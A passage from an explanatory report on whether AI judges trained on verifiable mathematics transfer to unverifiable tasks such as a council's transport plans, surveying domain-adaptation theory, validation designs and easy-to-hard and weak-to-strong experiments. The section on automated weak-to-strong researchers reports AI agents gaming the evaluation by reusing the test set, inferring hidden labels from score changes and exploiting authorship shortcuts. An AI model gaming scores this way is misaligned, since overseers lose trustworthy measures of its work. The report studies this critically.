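A real model could learn far more than two rules. Extra rules can only raise the divergence, because there are more pairs to choose from, and can only lower the joint error, because there are more candidates for the best rule. A large language model can probably represent some rule that judges both proofs and plans well, which would make the joint error small. But it can also represent a second rule that gives the same verdicts on proofs and the opposite verdict on any plan that mentions trams. The two rules then disagree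 on every plan about trams and on no proofs, so half the divergence is 1 and the limit is at least 100%. A less flexible model would have a smaller divergence, but it might not be able to represent any rule that judges both domains well.

### What the bound is good for

Ben-David and colleagues tested whether the quantities in the bound at least track real errors, though they did not expect the numbers themselves to be useful. They used Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, kitchen goods and electronics, with 1,600 labelled reviews of each kind. A simple classifier used counts of words and word pairs to tell positive reviews (four or five stars) from negative ones (one or two). To approximate the distance between two kinds of product, they trained another classifier to guess which kind an unlabelled review was about. The more easily it could tell them apart, the greater the distance. When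 the review classifier was tested on clothing, training on more distant products led to more errors. For books and DVDs, though, the distance alone was well above one half, so the bound was no use.

They treated the joint error as negligible for reviews because one rule that rewards praise and penalises complaints should work for any product, even if a word like "heartwrenching" is praise for a novel and doesn't appear in reviews of deep fryers. People who expect judging skill to transfer are making a similar claim about good arguments. The researchers could check their claim against the star ratings, but the council has no such ratings for transport plans.

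The same paper also considers a developer who has some target labels and can train on both sets, choosing how much weight each receives. For the rule-class size the paper uses and a total divergence of 0.715, a developer with more than about 3,130 target labels does best to ignore the source data, however much of it there is. The figure comes from a calculation for simple classifiers, so it is not an estimate of how many transport plans to label. But the calculation does show that adding labelled mathematics eventually stops reducing the error, because the remaining error comes from the difference between the domains.

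Ben-David and colleagues extend the bound to several sources and show that a weighted mixture may resemble the target more closely than any one source does. For example, a mixture of civil engineering sums, accounting exercises and contract law might resemble a transport plan more closely than algebra does. This gives some support to Amodei's argument for training on many subjects, provided that one rule still does well on both the mixture and the target.

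### When no training question resembles the target

A developer who sees that the mix of questions will change can reweight the training data to give more weight to the source questions most like the target's. For example, if 10% of the labelled proofs are long but half the proofs the judge will see later are long, the developer would count each long proof five times (0.5 divided by 0.1) and each short one about 0.56 times (0.5 divided by 0.9). If no kind of question is more than five times as common in the target as in the source, the target error is at most five times the source error, so a judge that is wrong on 2% of source questions is wrong on at most 10% of target questions. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) describes this bound as folklore among researchers.

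The guarantee disappears if the source lacks a kind of question that the target contains. The weight for transport plans would be their share of the target divided by zero, and the source has no transport plans to apply it to. Even where every kind of question appears in the source, the weights can be enormous. *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios* (Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) gives the example of two bell curves of the same shape, for which the weight grows exponentially with the square of the distance between their centres.

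No training method can guarantee a good judge of unverifiable questions using only labels from verifiable ones. For example, two cities could publish the same plans, yet every right verdict on them in one city could be wrong in the other. Perhaps detailed plans turn out better in the first, while vague plans turn out better in the second because they leave officials room to adapt. The labelled proofs are the same in both cities, so training produces the same judge. Its error rates in the two cities add up to 100%, so it must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a general result of this kind. Some developers try to make the two domains look alike to a model by training its internal representation until another model can't tell which domain a question came from, but the text adds that this does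 not create the missing labels.

Reweighting can also do harm. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that reweighting can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the two tasks look identical in all the data available for training. A developer therefore could not tell beforehand whether reweighting would help or harm.

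*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports that transfer needs both a small joint error and a small divergence, even under covariate shift. Covariate shift is the common assumption that the mix of questions changes but the right verdict on any particular question stays the same. If the divergence is small but the joint error is not, the learned rule can be wrong more than half the time with high probability. The flexible judge described above meets only the joint error condition, since a good rule for both domains probably exists but nothing in the labels directs training towards it.

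Even under favourable assumptions, a developer can need an impractical amount of data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner assume that the source and target are very closely related and that a small class of rules contains a perfect one for the target. The number of examples required still grows without limit as the number of possible questions grows. In some settings, though, most of those examples can be unlabelled target questions. This would suit the council if its problem met the conditions, because unlabelled plans are easy to collect.

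All of these results concern a learner whose only information about plans comes from the source labels and the unlabelled text. A pretrained language model starts with much more, so the impossibility results don't apply to it directly. They do imply that any success with plans must come from something other than the labelled mathematics, and pretraining is the obvious candidate. Measuring its contribution requires experiments.

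### Guarantees that rest on other assumptions

Some newer theory gives stronger guarantees by assuming more about the rules. Kalavasis and his co-authors study rules that are low-degree polynomials. These functions are smooth and have few bends, so one that is close to the truth in one region can't be too far from it in another. For a target distribution with a single broad hump, such as a bell curve, they prove that target error is at most source error times a factor that depends on the polynomial's degree and on how concentrated the source is relative to the target. The source can leave out parts of the target, and in a more general version the two need not overlap at all.

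Their results for yes-or-no features are more relevant to judges. Suppose a judge's error depends only on one feature, and that feature has the same value in every training question. The error can then be zero throughout training and large afterwards. For the council, the feature could be whether the question has an answer key, which is "yes" for every labelled example and "no" for every plan. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that errors of this type are the only obstacle to transfer for low-degree rules, so transfer holds if no single feature has much influence on the error. To rely on this result, a developer would need to know that having an answer key has little effect on the judge's errors, which is close to what the two sides dispute.

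Neural networks don't have the rigidity that the proof relies on. Kalavasis and colleagues trained a polynomial and a six-layer network to copy a regular wave pattern, using points from one rectangle. Outside the rectangle, the polynomial continued the pattern correctly over a fair distance, while the network failed completely. The network was tiny and had no pretraining, so the result can't be extended to language models, but it does rule out a general theorem of the same kind for neural networks.

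*Learning to Extrapolate* relaxes the assumption about the source differently, by considering whether a model has seen the parts of a question separately. Suppose a table has a row for each subject and a column for each kind of task, and the developer has labels for most cells. If the entries follow a simple enough pattern, the filled cells determine the missing ones. For example, a judge could have practised on cost estimates for bridges and long plans for software, but never on a long plan for bridges. This would help with an unfamiliar subject, but less so if the whole column of unverifiable tasks is missing, because the table then has no labelled examples of those tasks.

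Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found a practical way to tighten the 2010 bound. Ben-David's divergence covers every pair of rules in the class, but a developer only cares about one judge. Rosenfeld and Garg keep that judge fixed and train a second model, the critic, to agree with it on source questions and disagree with it on target questions. They bound the judge's target error by the sum of its source error, the critic's extra disagreement on the target, and an allowance for sampling. If no reasonably simple critic can agree with the judge on mathematics while disagreeing with many of its verdicts on plans, the judge is probably right about most plans.

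This replaces the unknown joint error with the assumption that the truth departs from the judge's verdicts on the target no more sharply than the best critic does. In the two-rule example, a judge using the error-counting rule has the approval rule as its critic. The limit is 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45, much lower than 0.70, but the judge's real error is 0.50. The assumption fails because the truth differs from both rules. For a judge using the approval rule, the limit is also 0.45, and it holds because the real error is 0.20.

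Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets, covering everyday objects, satellite pictures and medical images. With ordinary training, the most cautious version of the limit held in every case, though it overstated the error by 28 percentage points on average. A tighter version held in 98.9% of cases. Four earlier methods that estimate accuracy without labels came closer on average, but they overestimated accuracy in 70% to 88% of cases, and by more as the true error grew. This is a serious problem for an overseer, who most needs a warning when the judge is far from its training questions.

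The method works less well when training has deliberately made the two domains look alike inside the model, because the critic then distinguishes them less well. The tighter version held in only 75% of those cases. Training the critic is also difficult because the usual methods can't directly maximise the number of disagreements, so developers maximise a smoother substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the existing substitutes can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data. The paper's replacement found more disagreement in almost 80% of the scenarios tested. A critic that disagrees too little makes the limit too low, so a reassuring figure warrants some care.

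For the transport plans, the limit would probably be valid but unhelpful. It should be easy to find a critic that matches a flexible judge's verdicts on proofs but contradicts many of its verdicts on plans, since the four rules compared earlier already behave this way. The image datasets were also easier in that a picture of a bus still shows a bus when the camera changes, whereas the standard for a good answer may change when a judge moves from proofs to plans.

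*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) describes an algorithm that receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, then either rejects the target domain or accepts it with a guarantee on its error there. The guarantee still includes an allowance for the joint error. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends this approach to networks with one hidden layer, if the training inputs stay within limits and extreme values are rare. Neither paper gives a comparable guarantee for anything like a large language model.

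*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that these algorithms may reject a whole target domain because of a tiny shift, and compares them with learners that abstain on individual questions. Those learners must rarely give a wrong verdict on the target and rarely abstain on the source, but the definition allows them to abstain on every transport plan. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that abstaining wherever the training data leave the answer open can mean abstaining on everything, even when the source and target are identical.

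The council might still prefer a judge that abstains, because it could pay human reviewers instead. Abstaining makes sense whenever human review costs much less than a wrong verdict. But it doesn't help the developer, who wanted to use the judge because there weren't enough human reviewers.

### The validation problem

If theory can't certify the judge, the developer could try to test it, but a test needs the same missing labels. To measure transfer, a researcher has to score the judge on target questions before and after training, and can't compute either score if nobody knows the right verdicts. This is why Bowkis and colleagues find training proxies hard to validate.

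They see two solutions. One is to understand generalisation well enough to predict the result without a test. The other is to find better ways to evaluate the true task, perhaps with debate or another method of scalable oversight, and use these to check the proxy. They acknowledge that anyone who could reliably evaluate the true task could train on those evaluations and wouldn't strictly need the proxy, though it might still take fewer resources to train on the proxy and use the evaluations only for checking.

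Until then, researchers test on questions that resemble the unverifiable ones but have verifiable answers. They use four main designs, each of which leaves out part of the difficulty.

In a design called sandwiching, experts know the answers, but the judge and the people who train it don't. The name refers to the system under test, which sits between non-experts who can't check its work and experts who can. A developer might ask transport engineers to compare 400 pairs of old proposals, train a judge on mathematics alone, and then see how often the judge agrees with the engineers. Bowkis and colleagues propose using such tasks to test whether oversight methods help non-experts.

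These tasks are hard only for non-experts. Where experts share a mistake, the hidden labels contain it, and a judge that repeated it would score well. For example, the engineers may all have learned to trust the same flawed traffic model, and a judge that spotted the flaw would score lower.

A researcher can also test a model on questions that were open when its training data ended and have since been settled. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving an AI agent the notes, code and meeting records of a finished research project up to some date, then measuring how well it carries on against what the human team did. To test a judge, a researcher could show it two proposed next steps and see whether it prefers the one that worked. Older, weaker models have earlier cut-off dates, which leaves more finished projects to test on, but they may not generalise in the same way as the model a developer wants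 to use.

Long-term plans fit this design badly. If a ten-year plan finished last month, the model may have read nine years of news about its delays before the cut-off date. Projects that start and finish after the cut-off avoid this problem, but they are short. The outcome is also known for only one of the council's two drafts, because the city builds only one. Even for that plan, one outcome is weak evidence about the quality of the judgement, since a good decision can turn out badly because interest rates rose.

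**Leaving out whole domains.** The developer takes several fields that have answer keys, trains the judge on all but one, and tests it on the one left out, then repeats the process with each of the others. The whole field has to be left out, because setting aside a random tenth of the questions would only test the judge on new questions from familiar subjects. The developer also mustn't use the omitted field to choose settings or decide when to stop training. The developer can't remove the field from pretraining, so the test covers only the effect of the judge's own training.

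In a small example with image classifiers, Rosenfeld and Garg tried to make the over-optimistic methods more cautious by tuning them on all but one of eleven datasets, then checked them on the remaining one. The methods came fairly close to the intended reliability but did not reach it, even though all eleven datasets consisted of pictures. Results from leave-out experiments on judges belong with the other experiments on new subjects.

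This design has the same gap as training on many verifiable subjects. Every omitted field has an answer key, so a judge could pass every test by using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right verdict in the source domain but not in the target.

The remaining design compares judges trained on different subjects and needs no labels. The developer trains one judge on mathematics and another on, say, contract law, then compares their verdicts on pairs of the council's plans. If they disagree on 45% of pairs, at least one judge is wrong about each of those pairs. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 45%, and the worse judge is wrong at least 22.5% of the time.

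Although disagreement can expose a bad pair of judges, agreement can't establish that a pair is good. In the two-rule example, the rules agree on 55% of plans, and the figures in the table imply that both are wrong on 12.5% of all plans. More than a fifth of their shared verdicts are therefore mistakes, but comparing their verdicts would not reveal this. Working out accuracy from agreement requires an assumption about how the judges' errors relate, such as independence, and two judges that began as the same pretrained model are unlikely to satisfy it.

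A developer can make the comparison stricter by deliberately searching for disagreement, as Rosenfeld and Garg's critic does. Marchant and colleagues describe a related method that trains a set of models to agree on the training data and disagree on unfamiliar data, which can reduce reliance on shortcuts. If the developer searches hard and still can't produce a second judge that matches the first on every source domain but contradicts it on plans, that is better evidence than agreement between two judges it already had.

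### How many domains it takes

Leave-out tests can look more convincing than they are because they involve so many questions. A researcher might test a judge on ten omitted fields, with 1,000 questions in each, and report an average over 10,000 verdicts. That average is a precise estimate of the judge's accuracy in those ten fields, but the council wants to know about an eleventh, and for that the test provides only ten observations, one per field.

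Once each field has many questions, testing a judge in more fields improves the estimate of its average accuracy more than adding questions does. Suppose the judge's accuracy averages about 80% and varies between fields with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With ten fields and 1,000 questions in each, the standard error of the average, which measures how far it is likely to be from the true average over all such fields, is 3.2 points. It is still 3.2 points with 100,000 questions in each field, but it falls to 2.3 with twenty fields of 1,000 questions each.

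An overseer may care less about the average than about how often training fails to transfer. Suppose a field passes if the trained judge beats its untrained version there by a margin fixed in advance, and all ten omitted fields pass. If the true failure rate among fields of this kind were 26%, the chance of ten passes in a row would be 0.74^10, or about 5%. By the usual standard, then, ten passes out of ten rule out only failure rates above 26%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n passes and no failures is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

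| Omitted domains, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

It takes 59 passes without a failure to bring the upper limit down to 5%. With one failure, it takes 93 domains in total. Nine passes and one failure leave an upper limit of 39%.

The domains also have to be independent. A judge that handles two of algebra, geometry and number theory will very probably handle the third, so the three count for little more than one observation. Counting related cases separately can easily inflate the number of observations. Rosenfeld and Garg, for example, report the share of cases in which their limit held, but those cases combine several kinds of shift and several training methods within each of 11 datasets. If each dataset counts as one observation, a perfect record gives 11 observations and an upper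 limit of 24% on the failure rate.

Few developers could find 59 unrelated fields with good answer keys. They might instead split the fields they have, or train twenty judges and report only the one that passed in every field. Either would invalidate the calculation, which assumes independent fields and a judge chosen before the test.

The 5% limit also assumes that the tested domains are a random draw from the ones the developer cares about. All 59 have answer keys, so they could not have included a domain like transport planning. The limit therefore applies to other verifiable domains, and it extends to unverifiable ones only if they resemble the tested domains in whatever affects transfer. Testing more verifiable domains would lower the limit but would not make that resemblance any more likely.

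A developer can learn a little about resemblance by omitting fields at different distances from the training set. The classifier test that Ben-David and colleagues used on product reviews needs no labels, so the developer could use it to estimate how far physics, contract law and transport plans each are from mathematics, and then check whether the judge improves less in more distant fields. If training adds 12 points in physics, 7 in economics and 1 in contract law, the council should expect it to help little with transport plans. If it adds about 10 points in all three, the council has more reason for hope, but it still has to assume that the pattern continues beyond the most distant field with an answer key.

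## Experiments that move judges from easy questions to hard ones

To test transfer across difficulty, researchers train a model on easy questions and test it on hard ones from the same subject. The hard questions stand in for unverifiable ones. The researchers have labels for the hard questions but use them only to score the test, so the model trains without those labels, as it would have to if the questions were unverifiable.

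Researchers need to score the model on hard questions before and after training it on easy ones. They also need the score of the same model trained on labels for hard questions, which the council's developer would not have. If training on easy labels brings the model close to that score, lacking the hard labels makes little difference. However, much of this work trains models to answer hard questions rather than to judge answers.

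### Judges trained on easier mathematics

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained judges using MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. Training used solutions and answers for the easy problems, but at most the questions for the hard ones.

They built two kinds of judge from the easy problems. An outcome reward model predicts whether a whole solution reaches the right answer. A process reward model predicts whether each step is correct, and is trained on step labels from either people or an automatic method. With the human labels, a model trained on both tasks did best. The team expected judges to handle harder problems better than the models that write solutions, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

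The first test used the judge to choose among solutions. A generator, which had also trained only on easy problems, wrote many solutions to each test problem. The baseline was majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. Weighted voting adds up the judge's scores for the solutions that give each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If seven solutions give 12 and five give 15, a majority vote picks 12. But if the judge scores the seven at 0.3 each and the five at 0.8 each, the totals are 2.1 and 4.0, so weighted voting picks 15.

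Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and its advantage was larger on the hard levels. The larger generator, with 34 billion parameters, solved 52.5% of 500 test problems when the judge ranked 1,024 solutions to each. Majority voting over 256 solutions reached 43% to 46%, depending on the training data. Some of the gap between the judge's result and majority voting may come from the extra solutions.

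Sun et al. then trained a smaller generator on the judge's scores. The table shows the generator's accuracy (%) with judges trained on human step labels and on automatic ones.

| Generator | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human step labels:** before reinforcement learning | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| Rewarded by the answer key, easy problems only | 42.0 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
| Judge's scores added, all problems | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
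| **Automatic step labels:** before reinforcement learning | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| Rewarded by the answer key, easy problems only | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| Judge's scores added, all problems | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

The best result, 34.0%, beat the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all five levels, but most of the improvement was on the easy levels. The averages imply that about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so adding the judge's scores helped solve roughly two more hard problems in each case. With a different training algorithm, a generator trained on all the problems solved 10.7% of the hard ones, while one trained only on easy problems solved 16.0%. The judge was good at picking one solution out of many but much less useful for teaching a generator to solve hard problems.

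The results for code were similar. When a judge trained on introductory programming problems picked the best of 16 programs, the share of interview-level problems that the larger generator solved completely rose from 6.0% to 10.7%. On competition problems, the share rose from 1% to 3%, which is two more problems out of 100.

Sun and colleagues evaluated their judges mainly by how much the judges helped the generator, and compared them with voting without a judge. That doesn't separate what the easy labels taught the judges from what the pretrained model could already do. Comparing each judge with itself before training would have measured transfer more directly.

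### How much of the gap easy labels close

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, studied the move from easy questions to hard ones in models that answer questions rather than judge answers. They measured hardness in seven ways. Six concern difficulty for people: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length and number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how poorly smaller models predict the answer. The questions covered school and college science, general-knowledge trivia and arithmetic word problems.

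Their measure, Supervision Gap Recovered, uses three accuracies, all on hard test questions:

Supervision Gap Recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) ÷ (Hard − Unsupervised)

"Easy" and "Hard" are the accuracies after training on easy and on hard questions, and "Unsupervised" is the accuracy with no examples. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 58% after easy ones and 60% after hard ones, training on easy questions has recovered 8 of the 10 points gained by training on hard ones, or 80%.

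In most experiments the figure was between 70% and 100%. Some experiments used only 160 training questions, and others only put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. Ten school questions are too few to teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues concluded that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has. This supports the premise that models acquire the skill in pretraining and labels only bring it into use. When hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, or contained twice as many mistakes, training on easy questions often gave higher accuracy on hard questions than training on hard ones did.

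The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between the training examples and the test questions grew. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the performance gap and third-grade examples 57%. These percentages don't show how large the gap was. A model that recovers 90% may have gained nine points of a ten-point gap or 0.9 points of a one-point gap, and its answers to hard questions may still be mostly wrong.

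Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, challenged the result by asking who finds a question hard. They used published results from thousands of language models on six sets of questions to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability, as designers of school tests do with pupils. In their formula, the chance of a right answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)), so a model is right half the time when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and about 73% of the time when its ability is one point higher.

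They sorted each set into ten groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group and tested it on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring groups and less as the gap in difficulty grew. When the gap was large, training sometimes made the model worse.

They also found that difficulty for models had little to do with difficulty for people. Questions from any one school grade were spread fairly evenly across the ten groups. So the "easy" questions in the 2024 experiments probably included many that models find hard, which would make the step up to "hard" questions smaller than it looked. This helps developers, who can only label questions that people find easy. But it can't fully explain the 2024 result, which also held when difficulty was measured using models. Hase's team mostly used models without instruction training, which may have benefited more from a few examples.

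### Learning from a weaker judge

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) varied the quality of the labels rather than the difficulty of the questions. The team wanted to know what happens when people supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct labels, then had it label new questions, some of which it got wrong. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those flawed labels. To estimate the best the student could do, they trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels.

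The result is the performance gap recovered:

Performance gap recovered = (Student − Weak supervisor) ÷ (Ceiling − Weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor would recover none of it. The formula resembles Hase's but uses the weak supervisor as the baseline instead of the untrained student. Hase and his co-authors pointed out that an untrained strong model may already do much better than a trained weak one, so some of the gap recovered may not come from the training.

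On 22 language tasks, such as recognising the sentiment of a text or whether one sentence follows from another, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. The result on reward modelling, which means predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, matters more for judges. On that task, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

Burns and colleagues left open why reward modelling did so much worse, but their experiments offer two partial explanations. Students copied the supervisor's mistakes if they trained for too long. Stopping at the best moment raised recovery by about 5 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct labels. The difference between preferred and rejected answers may also have been less prominent inside the model than, for example, the difference between praise and complaint. Before training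 on the weak labels, the team had the student practise predicting the text of the conversations, without the preferences. This raised recovery by 10 to 20 points, and the two changes together brought it to between 30% and 40%.

Another possible reason is that the student had already seen many of the language tasks in some form, since the internet is full of film reviews and quiz questions, but had seen much less of what OpenAI's raters preferred. If that is the cause, the reward-modelling result is the better guide to what overseers should expect. The ceiling also measured only agreement with human preferences, so a student that reached it would have learned the raters' mistakes too.

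Later theory gives some support to the first explanation. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and concludes that the weak model must generalise well and be well calibrated, and that the student should not train for too long. The council's reviewers would fall short on both generalisation and calibration, since they have had little chance to check their confidence about a ten-year plan against the outcome.

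### Gains that do not travel

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained strong reward models on a weak model's preferences, then tested them on other preference datasets for the same quality, such as harmlessness, with different prompts and raters. One strong model beat its weak supervisor by 1.48 points on the dataset it was trained on, but by only 0.52 on another. Some strong models did worse than their supervisors.

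Their explanation is that training on one dataset pulls the model's internal representations towards the quirks of that dataset. They added a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model, which gave the best or equal best result in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student still ended 2.61 points below its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset. This is consistent with the idea that a judge's useful skill comes from pretraining and that later training can damage it.

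Le and colleagues' figures also show a weakness in performance gap recovered as a metric. One method scored 1,537.5% on its own dataset, which can happen only if the ceiling is almost level with the weak supervisor, so that the formula divides by a number close to zero. They also reported raw differences in accuracy, which are easier to interpret.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argued that the usual test sets are too clean. In one experiment, a model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. The team chose one of the two at random and added extra punctuation to it, changed its tense, or wrote into the prompt that a character agreed with it. One of the methods they tested used a simple classifier trained to tell true from false on statements about which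 of two numbers is larger, while others used no labels. Accuracy fell when the irrelevant feature was conspicuous enough.

In another experiment, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions. A good judge would give correct solutions high scores, wrong ones low scores, and opinions something in between. No method did this reliably, and combining methods helped only in part. A judge that scores opinions as if they were clearly right or wrong would give the council a confident verdict on who deserves the tram. The models tested had 8 and 70 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so a stronger judge might do better.

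### Agents that search for better methods

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had worked on the weak-to-strong problem at Anthropic. The copies proposed training methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. Every task involved judging either which of two chat replies people preferred or whether a mathematics solution or a program was correct. The student model had 4 billion parameters and its supervisor had half a billion.

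Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on chat preferences. The agents recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. Most of the methods in the write-up rely on abilities the student already had. One method recovered 78% by estimating how likely each weak label is to be wrong, combining that estimate with the student's own preference before training, and training on the result. Another recovered 75% by discarding the half of the examples whose weak labels least fit how the student already groups similar texts.

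The team then applied the two leading methods to the mathematics and code tasks, changing only their settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same project, the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code, about double the human-tuned result for code. The second recovered 75% on mathematics but made the code judge worse, because it relied on the student's untrained verdicts, which were poor on code.

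The method that had recovered 78% produced no clear gain at full scale. When the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own preference data, accuracy improved by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that asking the model for only a single letter was too crude a way to get its initial preferences. This was one trial of one method, so it doesn't show whether the others would work on a large model.

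The 97% is also inflated, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and so used the test set to guide their search. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best. Others worked out the correct labels of the five examples they were least sure of by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The results on the mathematics and code tasks are better evidence, since the agents had not developed the methods on those tasks.

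Some of the agents' other tricks show how this kind of experiment can mislead. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and used it instead of the supervisor's labels. On code, agents grouped programs by which model seemed to have written them and learned which groups were more often correct. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, but Wen and colleagues found that methods built on these patterns also passed the tests on unfamiliar questions. For code, those questions were harder problems from the same collection, where a cue such as which model wrote the program works as well as it does on easy problems.

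The agents could improve their methods only because every attempt received a score. Anthropic hopes to develop methods this way and then use them on tasks with no score, such as judging how well someone has planned a research project. The developer's original question about transfer therefore applies to the training method too, since a method that works on chat, mathematics and code may not work on those tasks.

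### Whether the models had seen the answers

All the models in these experiments were pretrained on an enormous amount of text, which may have included the test questions. Hase and his co-authors acknowledged that they could not check this for the open models they used. A model that seems to generalize from school science to college science may only be recalling college answers from its training data.

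Their formula partly guards against this. If the model can already recite an answer without training, that also raises the unsupervised score, which the formula subtracts. But a few easy examples may prompt the model to recall answers it would not otherwise have produced, and the formula would count those as generalisation.

Burns and colleagues raised a broader version of the objection, which they called pretraining leakage. Even if a model has never seen a particular question, it has read people answering similar ones, so supervision can draw out an ability it already has. No one has written such answers to problems beyond human ability. They tested this with images, using a weak older classifier to supervise a stronger vision model that had learned from pictures without labels. The student did much better than its supervisor, so leakage isn't necessary for a student to improve, at least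 in recognising objects. For language, Hase and colleagues recommend private test questions or ones collected after the model's training cutoff.

The council's case is somewhere in between, because a model has been trained on many good and bad reviews of old tram lines but none covering how this plan turned out.

### A harder problem of the same kind

Researchers can score judges only on hard questions that someone has answered, which limits how hard the test can be. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions such as unsolved problems in science, where almost no amount of human effort produces reliable labels. The widest gap they tested was from third-grade to college questions, and recovery was already falling there.

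The hard questions also tend to be of the same kind as the easy ones. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that the evidence for rewards that scale without much human labelling comes mostly from mathematics and code, where outcomes are easy to check. A level-5 algebra problem needs more steps than a level-1 problem, and perhaps a cleverer idea, but it still has one right answer, so a judge can use the same standard for both.

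Transport plans are harder than algebra in some of the same ways, since they are longer and have more parts that must fit together. These experiments give the developer some reason to hope that a judge can handle that part of the difficulty, so one trained on short budgets might well cope with a long one. They provide little evidence about what happens when the subject changes or when different things make an answer good. A judge that had learned to count errors could transfer from level 1 to level 5, because the correct solution would still contain fewer of them, but it would still choose the draft that leaves out the price of the bridges.

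## Experiments that move judges to new subjects and new kinds of question

Moving a judge from Python to American history, or from arithmetic to matters of opinion, is closer to what the council's developer intends than moving it to harder algebra. Several teams have tried this since 2023. Most trained their judges on a mixture of material, and some did not compare the trained judge with the same model before training, so a good score in a new subject may have little to do with the training.

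### Sixty-nine changes of subject

In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of source and target domains for testing reward models. Since nobody can score a judge on unverifiable questions, they proposed testing judges on loosely similar moves between verifiable ones. Each model trained only on source examples and had to pick which of two responses better followed an instruction.

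Many of the moves are simply large. One goes from code to American history, another from cooking to mathematics, and another from ordinary Python to a version with altered syntax. After training on Python problems alone, the open model LLaMA-30B picked the better answer to history questions 84% of the time. The team also estimated what the model could do after training on the target domain itself, with up to 650 examples, and divided one figure by the other:

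elicitation = accuracy after source training ÷ accuracy after target training

For the move from code to history this came to 87%, which implies a ceiling of about 97%. But the model might have judged history well without training on code. Clymer and colleagues therefore scored an untrained rule, which picks whichever response is more predictable to the model, and counted only the improvement over that rule as the effect of training. If the rule scored 70% on history, training on code would have added 14 points, bringing accuracy to 84% against the ceiling of 97%. The untrained rule was often strong on these large moves, and Clymer and colleagues accept that this could explain much of the apparent transfer.

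The remaining pairs are designed to mislead the judge. In one, the instruction forbids something and then mentions that the responder would receive $100 for doing it. A judge trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the response that disobeyed. In another, the instruction asks for a wrong answer, but the judge still preferred the right one. In a further pair, the better response is always shorter in training and always longer in the test.

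Across all the target domains, the trained LLaMA-30B agreed with the untrained rule on 70% of examples and with the correct verdict on 66%. Larger models shared more mistakes with the untrained rule. They did better on the large moves but, on average, no better on the traps.

Clymer and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.2) between how well predictability identified good responses in a judge's training data and how much the judge relied on it afterwards. The correlation should be stronger if judges learned to use predictability as a shortcut because good responses in their training data tend to be predictable. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that pretrained models more easily pick up qualities common in internet text, such as sounding helpful and agreeable, though they regard their evidence as weak.

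This bears on the argument that pretraining makes a sensible rule easy to learn. Pretraining did seem to supply a rule here, but it was closer to "choose what a helpful person would write" than to "choose what follows the instruction". The two rules lead to the same judgment on most history questions. On the council's drafts, a judge using the first rule would presumably favour the plan that reads most like other plans.

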